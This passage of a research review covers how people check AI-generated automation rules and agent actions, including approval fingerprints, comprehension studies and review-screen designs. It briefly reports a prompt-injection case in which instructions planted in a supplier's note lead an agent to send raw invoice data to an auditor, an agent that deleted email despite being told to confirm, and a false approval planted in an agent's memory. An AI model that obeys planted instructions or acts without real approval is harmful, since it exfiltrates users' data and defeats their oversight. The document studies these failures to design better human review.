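|---|---|---|
| Everything the policy opens | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| One open location outside the reports area | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| What the new version adds (nothing) | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| What the new version removes (nothing) | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

Everybody used JSON first and then repeated the same tasks with the tool, so some of the improvement could come from practice. To estimate how much, Vatsa and colleagues assumed that practice alone explained the smallest gain, on a question where wrong answers fell from 12 to six. If practice had also corrected half of the wrong answers on the other questions, the scores would have reached about 33, 30 and 29, well short of the actual 41, 39 and 38. The estimate is reasonable, but it rests on a single question. Participants were also faster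 with the tool, but this is weaker evidence because they had already seen the policies.

The study shows that people with software experience can work out what a policy does far more reliably from a good summary than from code. It did not include people without technical training, who would struggle even with the short patterns. Participants also did not have to decide whether a policy was what they wanted.

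The method could still help with household rules. For the heating-and-door rule, software could go through the combinations of who is at home and report, "The door locks whenever Anna leaves, even if Ben is at home." A description of the rule's parts would omit this because it results from a missing condition.

### Words for events and states

Even the accurate read-back of the heating-and-door rule may mislead, because it begins with "When". Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023), in *Language and Temporal Aspects*, asked 11 Italian speakers with no programming experience to put together instructions for 24 everyday situations. Half called for a reaction to an event, and half for something that should continue during a state. Participants chose from five conjunctions and three verb forms, and explained their choices aloud.

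Participants found "as soon as" the clearest way to mark a moment, especially with "starts to", as in "as soon as it starts to rain". They associated "while" with something that lasts, especially with a form such as "it is raining". "If" and "when" could mean either a moment or a lasting state. One participant said that "when" meant the moment a man begins to speak, but later used it for the whole time it rains.

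"As long as" also suggested duration, but it made people think about the end of that period. One participant reasoned that an umbrella kept open as long as it is raining can be closed afterwards. The read-back "As long as nobody is home, the heating stays at 15 °C" could therefore lead people to expect the heating to come back on, which the stored rule won't do. A more accurate version would be "As soon as Anna's phone leaves the home area, set the thermostat to 15 °C. It stays there until somebody changes it."

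Software can choose the right conjunction only if it records whether a condition is an event or a state. One sensor may report both that a door opens (an event) and that it is open (a state), and Andrao and colleagues recommend that the system keep these as separate entries. A template can then use "as soon as" for the event and "while" for the state.

The order of the parts seems to matter less. Andrao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming*, returns to the same study and reports that participants put the trigger first in about three quarters of their choices. Some preferred to start with the action when safety was at stake, because they saw the action as the important part. The evidence on wording is suggestive at best, because the sample was tiny, the words were Italian, and participants composed instructions rather than predicting what a finished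 rule would do.

### Plain categories and real functions

A description can match the stored rule and still overstate what the rule will do if the rule uses a category that the software has to interpret. Suppose a user tells an AI agent never to "delete something". The agent calls functions named by many different developers, and one called "tidy mailbox" might delete messages, so something has to determine which functions the rule covers.

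In Yan's system, a language model classifies each function by reading its name, description and expected inputs. It does not run the function or look at the details of a particular call. Yan compared the model's labels with those of three people who had independently classified 120 functions, and then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the functions they should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

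Yan also tried having the system ask the user whenever the model reported low confidence. This reduced the share of missed functions to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model reported high confidence in most of its mistakes. When Yan had the model label ten difficult and ten clear functions ten times each, five of the difficult ones received different action labels across runs, while the clear ones always got the same labels.

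Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous and high-stakes functions, so the 14% is not an estimate for everyday use. However, nobody in this test tried to deceive the model with a misleading name. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. In the separate study with users, Yan used labels that a researcher had checked.

A read-back could show the gap by naming the functions behind the category, for example "Never delete something. This blocks: delete email, empty bin, remove file." A user who knows that the agent can also tidy the mailbox might notice that this function is missing from the list. A list of hundreds of functions would be too long to read, so the software might show only those it found hard to classify.

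### Tying approval to one version

An accurate read-back loses its value if the rule changes after the user approves it. A model might adjust the temperature while fixing something else, or a conflict checker might rewrite the trigger. Software can guard against this by tying the approval to one exact version of the rule.

1. The software freezes the draft and calculates a fingerprint, a short code that in practice comes out differently if even one character of the rule changes.
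2. It writes the read-back from the frozen draft.
3. When the user approves, it stores the approval together with the fingerprint.
4. Before activating the rule, it calculates the fingerprint again. If the two differ, the rule stays off and the user gets a new read-back to approve.

European payment law contains a similar requirement, known as dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, a payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee of a remote electronic payment. The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. A fraudster who alters the account number after the payer has confirmed therefore cannot reuse the confirmation. A standing rule has more parts than a payment, and the approval has to cover all of them, including details such as notification text.

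The check must also run outside the language model. The agent that deleted a researcher's email had been told to "confirm before acting", but that instruction relied on the model to follow it. Yan adds that an agent already running may do the damage before a person intervenes.

Giving the model accurate information about its permissions is not enough either. In one experiment, Chu planted a false approval in the agent's summary, and adding the true permissions to the summary only partly overrode it. Approvals should therefore be stored in a record that the model cannot write to, and the software that runs the rules should check that record and ignore what the model reports. A user's answer in a chat should be stored the same way, because if the person types "yes, but not at weekends" and the model passes this on as a yes, the rule goes live without the exception.

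Even a perfect fingerprint covers only what it is calculated from, so it can miss changes that alter a rule's effect but not its text. The heating-and-door rule refers to "the home area", and someone can widen that area in another menu without touching the rule. Anna can replace her phone with one that she leaves in the car. The agent with the "never delete" rule may gain a new function that the labelling model puts in the wrong category.

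Developers could include these definitions in the fingerprint, so that a change to the home area would switch the rule off until the user approves it again. That may be sensible for a lock, but with an agent whose functions change every week, users would get repeated requests to approve rules they thought were settled.

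## Do people understand what they approve?

An accurate read-back helps Anna and Ben only if they can work out from it what the rule will do. Researchers have tested how well people understand home rules, app permissions, data analyses and AI agents' answers. In each case people misread or overlooked a good deal, sometimes on subjects they knew well.

### How to measure understanding

Asking people whether they understood a rule is the easiest method, but their answers are weak evidence. They can be wrong about whether they understood it, and they tend to overstate how careful they were. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined how people handled the list of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app. Most of the 308 Android users surveyed online said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the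 25 other users interviewed in person could give concrete details of such an occasion.

A better test is to ask people to predict what the rule will do in a specific situation. For the first version of the heating-and-door rule, a researcher might ask, "Anna leaves at 8:10 and Ben is still in the kitchen. What happens to the front door?" Someone who says it stays unlocked has misunderstood the rule, even if they feel confident.

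Another test uses a seeded fault, an error that researchers put into a rule to see whether reviewers notice it. The researchers might tell participants that the family wants the door to lock when everyone has left, then show them the rule about Anna's phone. This is closer to a real review because participants have to compare the rule with what the family wants. But if someone misses the fault, the researchers can't tell whether they misunderstood the rule or just didn't look closely.

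A test of whether people understand what they approve needs correct rules as well as faulty ones. The unsafe approval rate is the share of faulty or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of correct ones. Suppose an app prints "This rule could endanger your home" in red above every draft, and reviewers reject everything. The unsafe approval rate is 0%, which looks perfect, but the legitimate approval rate is also 0%, so nobody gets a working rule. If reviewers approve everything instead, both rates are 100%. The gap between the rates is zero in both cases because the reviewers haven't told good rules from bad ones, and neither rate alone would show this.

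### Predicting what a short rule will do

Huang and Cakmak ran two online studies in which people predicted what short home automation rules would do. In the first, 60 people read rules such as "If it is raining, then turn the lights on" and chose from a list of possible outcomes. About half of them had no programming experience. The wording resembled the descriptions that IFTTT, a service for linking devices and apps, generates for its users' rules.

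When a single event triggered a rule, participants said in 76% of answers that the action would start at the moment of the event. When the trigger was a state, they said in only 37% of answers that the action would start when the state began, and many thought it could start at any time while the state lasted.

They also disagreed about when the lights would go off again, although nothing in the rules switched them off. They expected the lights to stay on in 56% of answers when the trigger was an event, but in only a third when it was a state, such as rain. Those who got the state rules wrong may have read them as "lights on while it rains", the same mistake as expecting the heating to come back up when Anna gets home.

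In the second study, 42 new participants built their own rules and then made predictions about rules the researchers supplied. The table shows four of the questions.

| Rule | Question | Answer the researchers expected | Participants who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the time is 6:00 pm, turn the lights on | Will the lights go off? | No | 39 of 42 |
| If it is snowing, set the thermostat to 75 °F | Will the thermostat turn off? | No | 27 of 42 |
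| If the time is between 7:00 and 10:00 am and it is below 40 °F outside, brew coffee | It was cold all night. When does the coffee start? | At 7:00 am | 26 of 42 |
| If I arrive home and the time is between 6:00 and 11:00 pm, turn the lights on | You arrive at 5:00 pm. Will the lights come on? | No | 24 of 42 |

The right answer to the coffee question is partly a matter of convention, since a product could reasonably start the coffee later in the period. Mistakes on the question about arriving home are harder to excuse. Eighteen people expected the lights to come on later, although the rule runs only when the person arrives, which happened an hour too early.

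That result also shows that accuracy depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In the first study, participants answered a more abstract question about rules that combine an event with a state, and 85% of their answers were right. When the second study described a particular evening, only 57% of participants answered correctly. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people and rules, but people may well agree with a general statement of how a rule works and still misjudge what it will do in a specific situation.

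Some participants also trusted rules that would almost never run. One rule unlocked the front door for ten seconds "if the doorbell rings and the time is 3:00 pm". Participants imagined expecting visitors at three, and 28 of the 42 said they would use this rule to let them in. Of these, 15 thought the bell would have to ring at exactly 3:00, and 13 thought it could ring up to a minute later. Under either reading, the rule would not unlock the door for a guest who arrived at 3:05.

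Andrao and colleagues cite Huang and Cakmak's recommendation to use different verbs for events and states, such as "turns" for an event and "I am currently at" for a state. Their own second study suggests that verbs alone are not enough, because its interface already used them. Participants had to create a rule that emailed them whenever they got to work on time for a 9:00 start. Half combined "I arrive at work" with "it turns 9:00 am", even though the option "I am currently at work" was right next to "I arrive at work". Their rule would send the email only if they arrived at exactly 9:00.

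The participants in these studies were not approving rules for their own homes, so they had no stake in the outcome. But they were concentrating on the question, which a person tapping through a review screen may not be. The rules were about as short and familiar as generated rules get, and a substantial minority of participants still wrongly predicted what some of them would do.

### Permissions on the Android install screen

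An app permission resembles a standing rule, since the user grants it once and the app can then use it repeatedly. When Felt and colleagues did their research in 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

Few people read the list of permissions. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, the researchers asked 24 people to install a coupon app on their own phones and watched them do it. Only four looked at the permissions. Another ten knew that the page listed permissions but didn't look, and the remaining ten didn't know, although they had just passed through the page.

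The survey also included a quiz. Each respondent answered three questions, picked at random from a set of 11, by ticking what a permission would allow an app to do. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Eight of 302 people, about 3%, got all three right. On average, people got 21% of the questions right, but 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Most people had some idea of what a permission meant but were wrong about its scope.

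One cause may have been the layout. Android printed a broad category in large type and the specific permission in small type beneath it. Under "Services that cost you money", the small type referred to calling phone numbers directly. Thirty people correctly thought this let an app place calls, but 27, probably misled by the large heading, thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. A read-back headed "Home security" above a rule that locks one door could mislead people in the same way.

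People who reported looking at permissions did only somewhat better than those who didn't (30% versus 19%). So even if every user had read the screen, most would probably still have misjudged what they were granting.

People have more reason to read the description of a rule they just asked for than a list written by the developer of a coupon app they want, so the figures for attention may be too pessimistic for generated rules. The figures for understanding are a more relevant warning, because a short label such as "lock the front door" can also leave people unsure what it covers.

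### Finding flaws in an accurate explanation

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten people a task closer to judging a draft. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree, and used marketing data at least once a month. None had professional experience of programming or data science. A language model wrote code for eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company, and the participants read its plain-language explanations of the methods and results.

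Participants saw the explanation but not the code. Virk and Liu checked every explanation against the code and corrected any errors, so the remaining flaws were in the analysis, not in its description. To make participants careful, they warned them in a highlighted note on every task that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. They also required participants to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings, and paid the three who did best a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

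Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and everybody missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although they would almost certainly have considered holidays when planning a sales campaign themselves.

Lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain these failures. Of the 79 flaws that participants did report, 72% involved technical content, so they could criticise technical work to some extent. About 41% of the reported flaws took neither technical nor marketing expertise to spot (a flaw could fall into several categories). Virk and Liu conclude that participants struggled to apply what they already knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Many discussed the general approach without examining the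 individual steps. One marketing associate found no obvious deficiencies in the comparison of two models, although the AI had reported the better-performing model's accuracy as a number nobody could easily interpret.

Participants were also better at spotting errors in what the explanation stated than at noticing what it left out. When the AI had to add new factors that might help predict sales, nobody named the factors it should have included. The missing step that turns the heating back up is the same kind of omission.

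Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 people to test whether a different presentation would help. They split each explanation into numbered steps, in case people were overlooking decisions within paragraphs. For half the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step, in case people accepted a decision because they couldn't think of another.

The steps clearly helped people notice only one of the flaws. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when shown the steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey and four of nine when shown both the steps and the alternatives.

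These groups are too small to establish much. If the layout made no difference, a gap as wide as eight of nine against five of ten would still turn up by chance about one time in seven. The AI's responses were also new in the second survey, so the layout was not the only change. Numbered steps are sensible to try on a review screen, but these results don't prove that they work.

On four tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Perhaps seeing any alternative made them think harder. On three other tasks, people who saw only the steps found more flaws. The alternatives for those tasks were technical and the flaws were simple, so the extra text may have distracted the people who saw them. For the heating-and-door rule, Ben could immediately judge an alternative like "when the last phone leaves", but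 a choice between two methods of detecting a phone would probably waste his time.

The study cannot show how many sound analyses these people would have rejected, because every task in the first survey had a flaw and participants listed shortcomings instead of approving or rejecting. Some of their criticisms were mistaken. For example, one person thought the AI should use more data for testing a model than for training it, which is usually bad practice.

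Virk and Liu also cite earlier research in which people with some programming ability used plain-language explanations to understand and fix generated code. Their results may therefore be too pessimistic about hobbyists who write scripts.

### Results that look right

A plausible result can also hide a mistake, even from an expert. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 18 people, mostly data journalists, make interactive maps. Nine were experienced in JavaScript, the programming language behind the maps. The other nine were near-novices in it, though several knew a great deal about map-making. In one version of the tool, participants could change a map through menus and sliders or by typing a request to a language model. The model's changes appeared on the map and in the settings panel.

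One participant asked the model to colour a map by the Democrats' lead in each area, but the model coloured it by the total number of votes. The new map looked reasonable, and the participant didn't notice the mistake despite having 15 years of experience with JavaScript. Another participant, a near-novice with no JavaScript experience, asked for the data in increments of 0.25. This participant looked at the settings panel and saw almost immediately that the model had switched to "Equal Interval", which was only part of the request.

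These are two incidents, and Ziegler and colleagues do not report how often either group missed a mismatch. They report that several participants relied on the settings panel to find out what the model had done, and that participants often could not tell from the map alone how much had changed. When participants used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, they largely ignored its written summaries of its changes. A panel of named settings seems to have been more useful to them than a written summary.

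The comparison with rules is limited because people can see a changed map at once, but have to imagine what a rule will do when they approve it. Huang and Cakmak's participants found this sort of prediction difficult.

### Faster checking and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, on how people check the work of an AI agent that looks things up on the web. All participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they probably found the task easier than most people would.

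In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed. The estimate is much like the 15 °C in the heating-and-door rule.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three experimental displays. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They identified wrong answers least often (39% of the time) with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and most often (65%) with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

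The third study compared the agent's original display with a new one built around the checklist. The original was a long record of the agent's actions with screenshots. The new one marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the evidence. Participants judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published for each outcome.

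| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

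Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, entirely because participants no longer rejected two right answers. The unsafe approval rate was 46% with both displays. Participants caught errors somewhat faster with the new display, but the study was so small that the true difference could be zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts were some guide to errors. With the new display, they felt about equally sure in both cases. The evidence is thin, because each average is based on only 11 mistaken approvals and the estimated increase in confidence ranges from almost nothing to very large. The green ticks are a plausible cause. The display followed the agent's own record, so participants saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded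 a requirement as complete.

A review screen could cause the same problem. If an app shows "Devices found ✓" and "No conflicts ✓" above the heating-and-door rule, Ben may take the ticks as a sign that the rule is fine. Both ticks are correct, but neither concerns whether he is at home.

Participants in the third study could also use a web browser freely, and many redid the agent's task themselves. That may have reduced the difference between the displays. People reviewing a rule can't check it this way.

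### Would people do better with home and email rules?

People probably understand the home rules they approve. A home rule may be one sentence long, while Virk and Liu's participants read several paragraphs about statistical methods. Most people also know more about their own front door than about splitting data for testing. Many would probably notice if the read-back had a temperature of 5 °C, or "unlock" where they wanted "lock".

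But Huang and Cakmak's rules were also one sentence long, and they used easy words about lights, doorbells and coffee. People still misunderstood when an action would start, whether it would end, and what would happen if the event came too early. The same questions apply to a generated rule, however familiar its devices are.

Omissions may be as hard to notice in a home automation rule as in a data analysis. Huang and Cakmak asked 42 people to write rules that kept the thermostat off as much as possible, except in cold weather. Of these, 33 wrote a rule that turned the heating on when it was cold, but only six of those 33 also wrote one that turned it off again. People who leave out a step when writing a rule themselves are unlikely to notice when software leaves out the same step.

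An email rule can have a similar gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "move messages from my bank out of the inbox", and the software creates a rule that moves everything from the bank's address to a folder. The read-back is short and correct, and the user has dealt with that bank for years. But the bank's next fraud alert will go into the folder too. To foresee this, the user has to think of messages unlike the monthly statements that prompted the request.

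Some researchers have come close to directly testing how people review home rules. Gallo and colleagues had people confirm generated rules but did not set out to compare how often they approved faulty and correct drafts. Vatsa and colleagues measured understanding of access policies among people with software experience. *Supporting end-user debugging of trigger-action rules for IoT applications* (Manca, Paternò and colleagues, 2019) reports that people found and corrected mistakes in their own home rules more accurately with a tool that simulates the situations in which a rule would run. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies how people repair incorrect automations. Unlike someone debugging a rule they already suspect, a person on a review screen has usually just asked for the rule and expects it to work.

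None of these studies gave non-technical users a mix of correct and faulty rules drafted from their own requests and recorded which ones they approved before activation. Such an experiment would be awkward to run because only the participant knows what the request meant. Researchers could first ask participants what should happen in a few situations, such as when Anna leaves while Ben is at home. They could then add a fault that contradicts one of those answers, show the participant the draft without a reminder of the answers, and record whether the participant approves it.

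## What should the review screen show?

People often miss what a description leaves out, so a review screen should state the important omissions outright. A poor screen for the first version of the heating-and-door rule, with Anna's phone as the trigger, might read:

> **Your "Leaving home" automation is ready!**
>
> Saves energy and keeps the house secure when everyone has gone out.
>
> **[ Turn it on ]**  Maybe later

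This text comes from the request, so it doesn't show Anna's phone or the 15 °C. Anna can't correct the rule from this screen or tell whether "Maybe later" deletes the draft.

A better screen would show the lines in the left column of this table. The right column, which the user would not see, lists the fault each line can reveal.

| Line on the screen | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| **You asked:** "When everyone has gone out, turn the heating down and lock the front door." | Any mismatch between the request and the lines below |
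| **Starts:** as soon as Anna's phone leaves the home area | The rule follows one person, not everyone |
| **Only if:** no conditions. The rule does not check whether anyone is at home. | A missing condition |
| **Does:** sets the thermostat to 15 °C and locks the front door | A wrong device, value or command |
| **Affects:** everyone in the house or garden. Uses the location of Anna's phone. | Ben could get locked out, and the rule tracks Anna |
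| **We assumed:** "down" means 15 °C. | A default that nobody chose |
| **Not included:** "everyone". We found no trigger for this and used Anna's phone. | A part of the request that the software dropped |
| **What changes:** the thermostat is at 20 °C now. After the rule runs, it stays at 15 °C until someone changes it. | Nothing turns the heating back up |
| **To undo:** you can switch the rule off at any time. This will not unlock the door or turn the heating up. | A mistaken belief that switching off reverses the effects |

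Below these lines come three buttons of equal size: "Turn on", "Change" and "Don't create".

### What each line needs

The review screen should show Anna's request word for word. A short title such as "Leaving home" leaves out "everyone", the word that would show her the mistake. If she added "but not at weekends" later in the chat, the screen should show that too. Quoting her won't reveal a need she never mentioned, such as getting back in from the garden.

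Showing the trigger, conditions and actions on separate lines makes a missing part visible. A sentence reads smoothly without a condition, but a line labeled "Only if: no conditions" may prompt the user to ask whether there should be one.

The screen also has to show how several triggers or conditions combine. In Google's Home app, which calls triggers "starters", any one of several starters can start an automation. For conditions, the user chooses whether all of them must hold or just one. Suppose Anna notices that the rule depends only on her phone, and adds Ben's phone as a second starter. This makes the rule worse, because the door will now lock when either of them leaves. She might have noticed the problem if the screen had shown the word "or" between the two starters.

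The "Affects" line matters most to people who did not ask for the rule. Google warns users of its script tool that everyone in the household can check when these automations start. A rule that starts when Anna's phone leaves home would give the household a record of when she goes out. The scope can also vary. Amazon's *Create an Alexa Routine in the Alexa App* explains how to apply a routine, Amazon's word for an automation, to the entire home or to one person's profile. For an email rule, the "Affects" line would name the accounts and folders, and anybody who might receive a message.

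Software can find many assumptions and omissions by comparing the request with the rule. It can list details in the rule that have no source in the request, such as 15 °C, as assumptions, and parts of the request that are missing from the rule, such as "everyone", as omissions. A language model would probably have to match the phrases, so these lists can contain mistakes.

Neither comparison reveals that the step to turn the heating back up is missing, because neither the request nor the rule mentions that step. A more general check can catch this by looking for any action with a lasting effect that no rule ends. The screen can then show that the effect will last until somebody changes it.

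The review screen should also describe each problem specifically. Google's app may show the general message "This automation contains errors" when a draft uses a device the home doesn't have, or when the user has not granted a permission. Its specific labels, such as "Missing address", are more useful because they show the user what to fix.

Showing the current setting helps people judge a new one. "15 °C" may mean little to someone who rarely looks at the thermostat, but a drop from 20 °C is easy to picture. A similar comparison could help with the rule that moves all of a bank's messages to a folder. If the mail app alerts the user only to messages in the inbox, the screen might show, "You now get an alert when your bank writes. With this rule, you won't." A user who reads that may well think of the fraud warnings they would miss.

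The buttons should make it as easy to change or refuse a rule as to accept it. Users accept Google's suggested automations by tapping "Save", but have to press and hold a suggestion to find the option to dismiss it. Someone who doesn't know this gesture can't get rid of the suggestion.

"Change" also has to cover more than one kind of correction. Gordon and colleagues point out that after finding a mistake, a user may need to reword the request, repair the result, or give up on the tool for that task. A user who sees that 15 °C should be 17 °C wants to edit the number, but one who realises the whole idea was wrong wants to start again from the request.

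### An experiment with four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information people need when they review an AI agent's actions rather than standing rules. The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media communities, and the paper does not report how technical they were. They approved or denied actions that an agent proposed to take with email, documents or purchases.

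In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

Each screen had 20 participants. Each participant made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total.

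| What the screen showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full history as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

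The unsafe approval rate fell by about 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, while the legitimate approval rate fell by only about six, so participants were not simply rejecting more of everything. Even so, people using the best screen approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

The extra information accounts for 22.5 of the 31 points of improvement. The third screen added the user's instructions and the history together, so the experiment can't show how much the instructions alone would have helped.

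Organising the same facts better may reduce unsafe approvals, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. For forbidden requests that depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with each layout.

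Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four principles. It quotes the user's original restriction, so reviewers don't have to remember it. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of events rather than the agent's own account. A single statement just above the buttons combines the action (the agent would send the file to the auditor) with the relevant history (the file contains raw invoice rows). The reviewer can open the events behind that statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence as missing.

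For the heating-and-door rule, the combined statement could be, "The door will lock when Anna leaves, even if Ben is still inside." The "Starts" and "Only if" lines would be the evidence for it. Hossain and colleagues' statement describes the effect without calling it a violation, which leaves the judgement to the reviewer. That suits home rules too, since the software may have no information about whether Ben minds.

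A combined statement can also mislead people if it is wrong. The study with participants used correct statements. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce these statements missed 7 of 120 violations and could not decide on another 6. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing undecided cases to a person and specifying what evidence is missing. A home app might show the message, "We can't tell whether Ben is at home, because his phone doesn't share its location."

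The results offer fair support for showing exact details and the user's own words, but weaker support for any particular layout. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were harmful, which may have made participants more alert than they would be at home. Reviewing a new rule is also a different problem, because there is no record of what the rule has done.

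### Replaying past events

An app can partly make up for that missing history by running the rule on last month's sensor records. A month may include dozens of departures, so the preview should show one example of each kind, including times when the rule would have done nothing. For Anna and Ben, it might look like this:

| What happened | Who was still at home | What the rule would have done |
|---|---|---|
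| Tuesday 8:10, Anna left | Ben | Locked the door and set the heating to 15 °C |
| Tuesday 9:05, Ben left | Nobody | Nothing |
| Wednesday 8:15, both left together | Nobody | Locked the door and set the heating to 15 °C |
| Saturday 10:30, Ben left | Anna | Nothing |

The second row shows a fault that is harder to foresee than the door locking with Ben inside. Ben has to unlock the door to go to work, and the rule does nothing when he leaves, so the door may stay unlocked while the house is empty. A preview that listed only the times the rule acted would not have shown this fault.

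The middle column helps because it shows the information the rule should have checked. ColDeco, a research tool for spreadsheets, similarly splits AI-generated formulas into helper columns that show intermediate results. If a formula calculates delivery charges from addresses, one helper column might show the postcode and the next the delivery zone. A user who sees a strange charge can then look along the row for the step that went wrong, without reading the formula.

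A spreadsheet already contains the rows that the formula will work on, whereas a home app has only past events. A replay of July shows little about heating in January, and a newly installed lock has no records. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted. It might leave the thermostat at 15 °C for the rest of the month, although Ben would have turned it up on the first cold evening.

The evidence that previews help is indirect, because the simulation tool Manca and colleagues tested was for people correcting rules they had made themselves.

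### Explaining why a rule could be risky

A user may understand exactly what a rule does and still not see the danger, so some researchers have tried adding a sentence about the risk.

In *Hybrid Prompt Learning for Generating Justifications of Security Risks in Automation Rules*, Breve, Cimino and Deufemia (2024) trained small language models to explain why IFTTT rules are risky. The researchers and 15 computer science students wrote the training examples, which were explanations for rules that an algorithm had flagged as risky. For a rule that posts the user's daily exercise summary on Twitter, the best model generated a warning that a bad result would be published automatically and could embarrass the user.

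On 557 rules kept for testing, the best model, a small one, wrote inaccurate explanations for 74 (13%), compared with 221 (40%) for ChatGPT-3.5 and 228 (41%) for Claude. The small model had the advantage of training on similar explanations, and current models may do much better than these older ones.

An explanation can warn about the wrong risks, as one of ChatGPT's mistakes shows. A rule made the lights blink when the user entered an area, and its author had joked in the description that this gave a spouse time to get a lover out of the house or pour a drink. ChatGPT warned about a breach of trust and excessive drinking, but did not consider that the lights might blink when somebody was going to bed.

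A wrong explanation on a review screen could scare people away from a good rule or draw their attention to the wrong danger. Breve and colleagues' test can't show how often a model would invent a risk for a harmless rule, because the algorithm had already flagged every test rule. They also evaluated the texts with automatic scores and their own checks, and didn't observe what users decided.

*Securing the smart home environment* (Martone, Cena and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment at the University of Turin. Sixteen people used a simulated app to decide whether to apply each of six home rules. If a rule was potentially harmful, the app showed a warning and let them reconsider. Eight of them saw only a short label, such as "Physical damage", while the other eight also saw an explanation in everyday language.

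The difference was clearest for a rule that turned off the lights when the last family member left. All 16 people initially wanted the rule. One of the eight who saw only the label changed their mind, compared with five of the eight who read that lights going off predictably could signal an empty house to a burglar. People also rated the explained warnings easier to understand, at 4.9 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the labels.

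Martone and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and acknowledge that it was too small for statistically significant results. If the wording made no difference, a gap as wide as one against five would occur by chance about one time in eight. Across all six rules, four people changed their minds after labels and six after explanations, a smaller gap. Most participants had recognised the dangerous rules before seeing any warning.

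It is also unclear whether the five people made a better decision, because switching the lights off by hand leaves the house just as dark. The explanation made the risk vivid without indicating how likely it was. A persuasive explanation like this could lower the legitimate approval rate.

For the heating-and-door rule, a useful warning would describe an everyday consequence: "Anyone in the garden without a key will be locked out." The three kinds of harm that Breve and colleagues' system covers mainly involve lost personal data, damage by outsiders, and attacks on online services. None quite fits a person locked out by a rule that works as written. A developer could attach a plain sentence like the garden warning to every rule that locks a door, which would also avoid the mistakes a model might make.

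### What current products show

Consumer and workplace products differ in how much they show users before saving a rule. Google Home's "Help me create" shows the draft before the user saves it. According to Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*, when a user requests a routine by voice, Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's assistant, creates and saves it first, then confirms that it succeeded or reports any errors. The user can change the routine straight afterwards.

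Apple added a feature called "Describe a Shortcut" to its Shortcuts app in iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Makes the Shortcuts App Much Less Intimidating* describes a test version in which the app outlines each action and automatically adds the result to the user's shortcuts. In Power Automate, a Microsoft tool for linking business apps, users review a suggested trigger and actions before they keep or refine the draft, according to Microsoft's *Create a cloud flow*.

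| Product | What the user can review | How the process ends |
|---|---|---|
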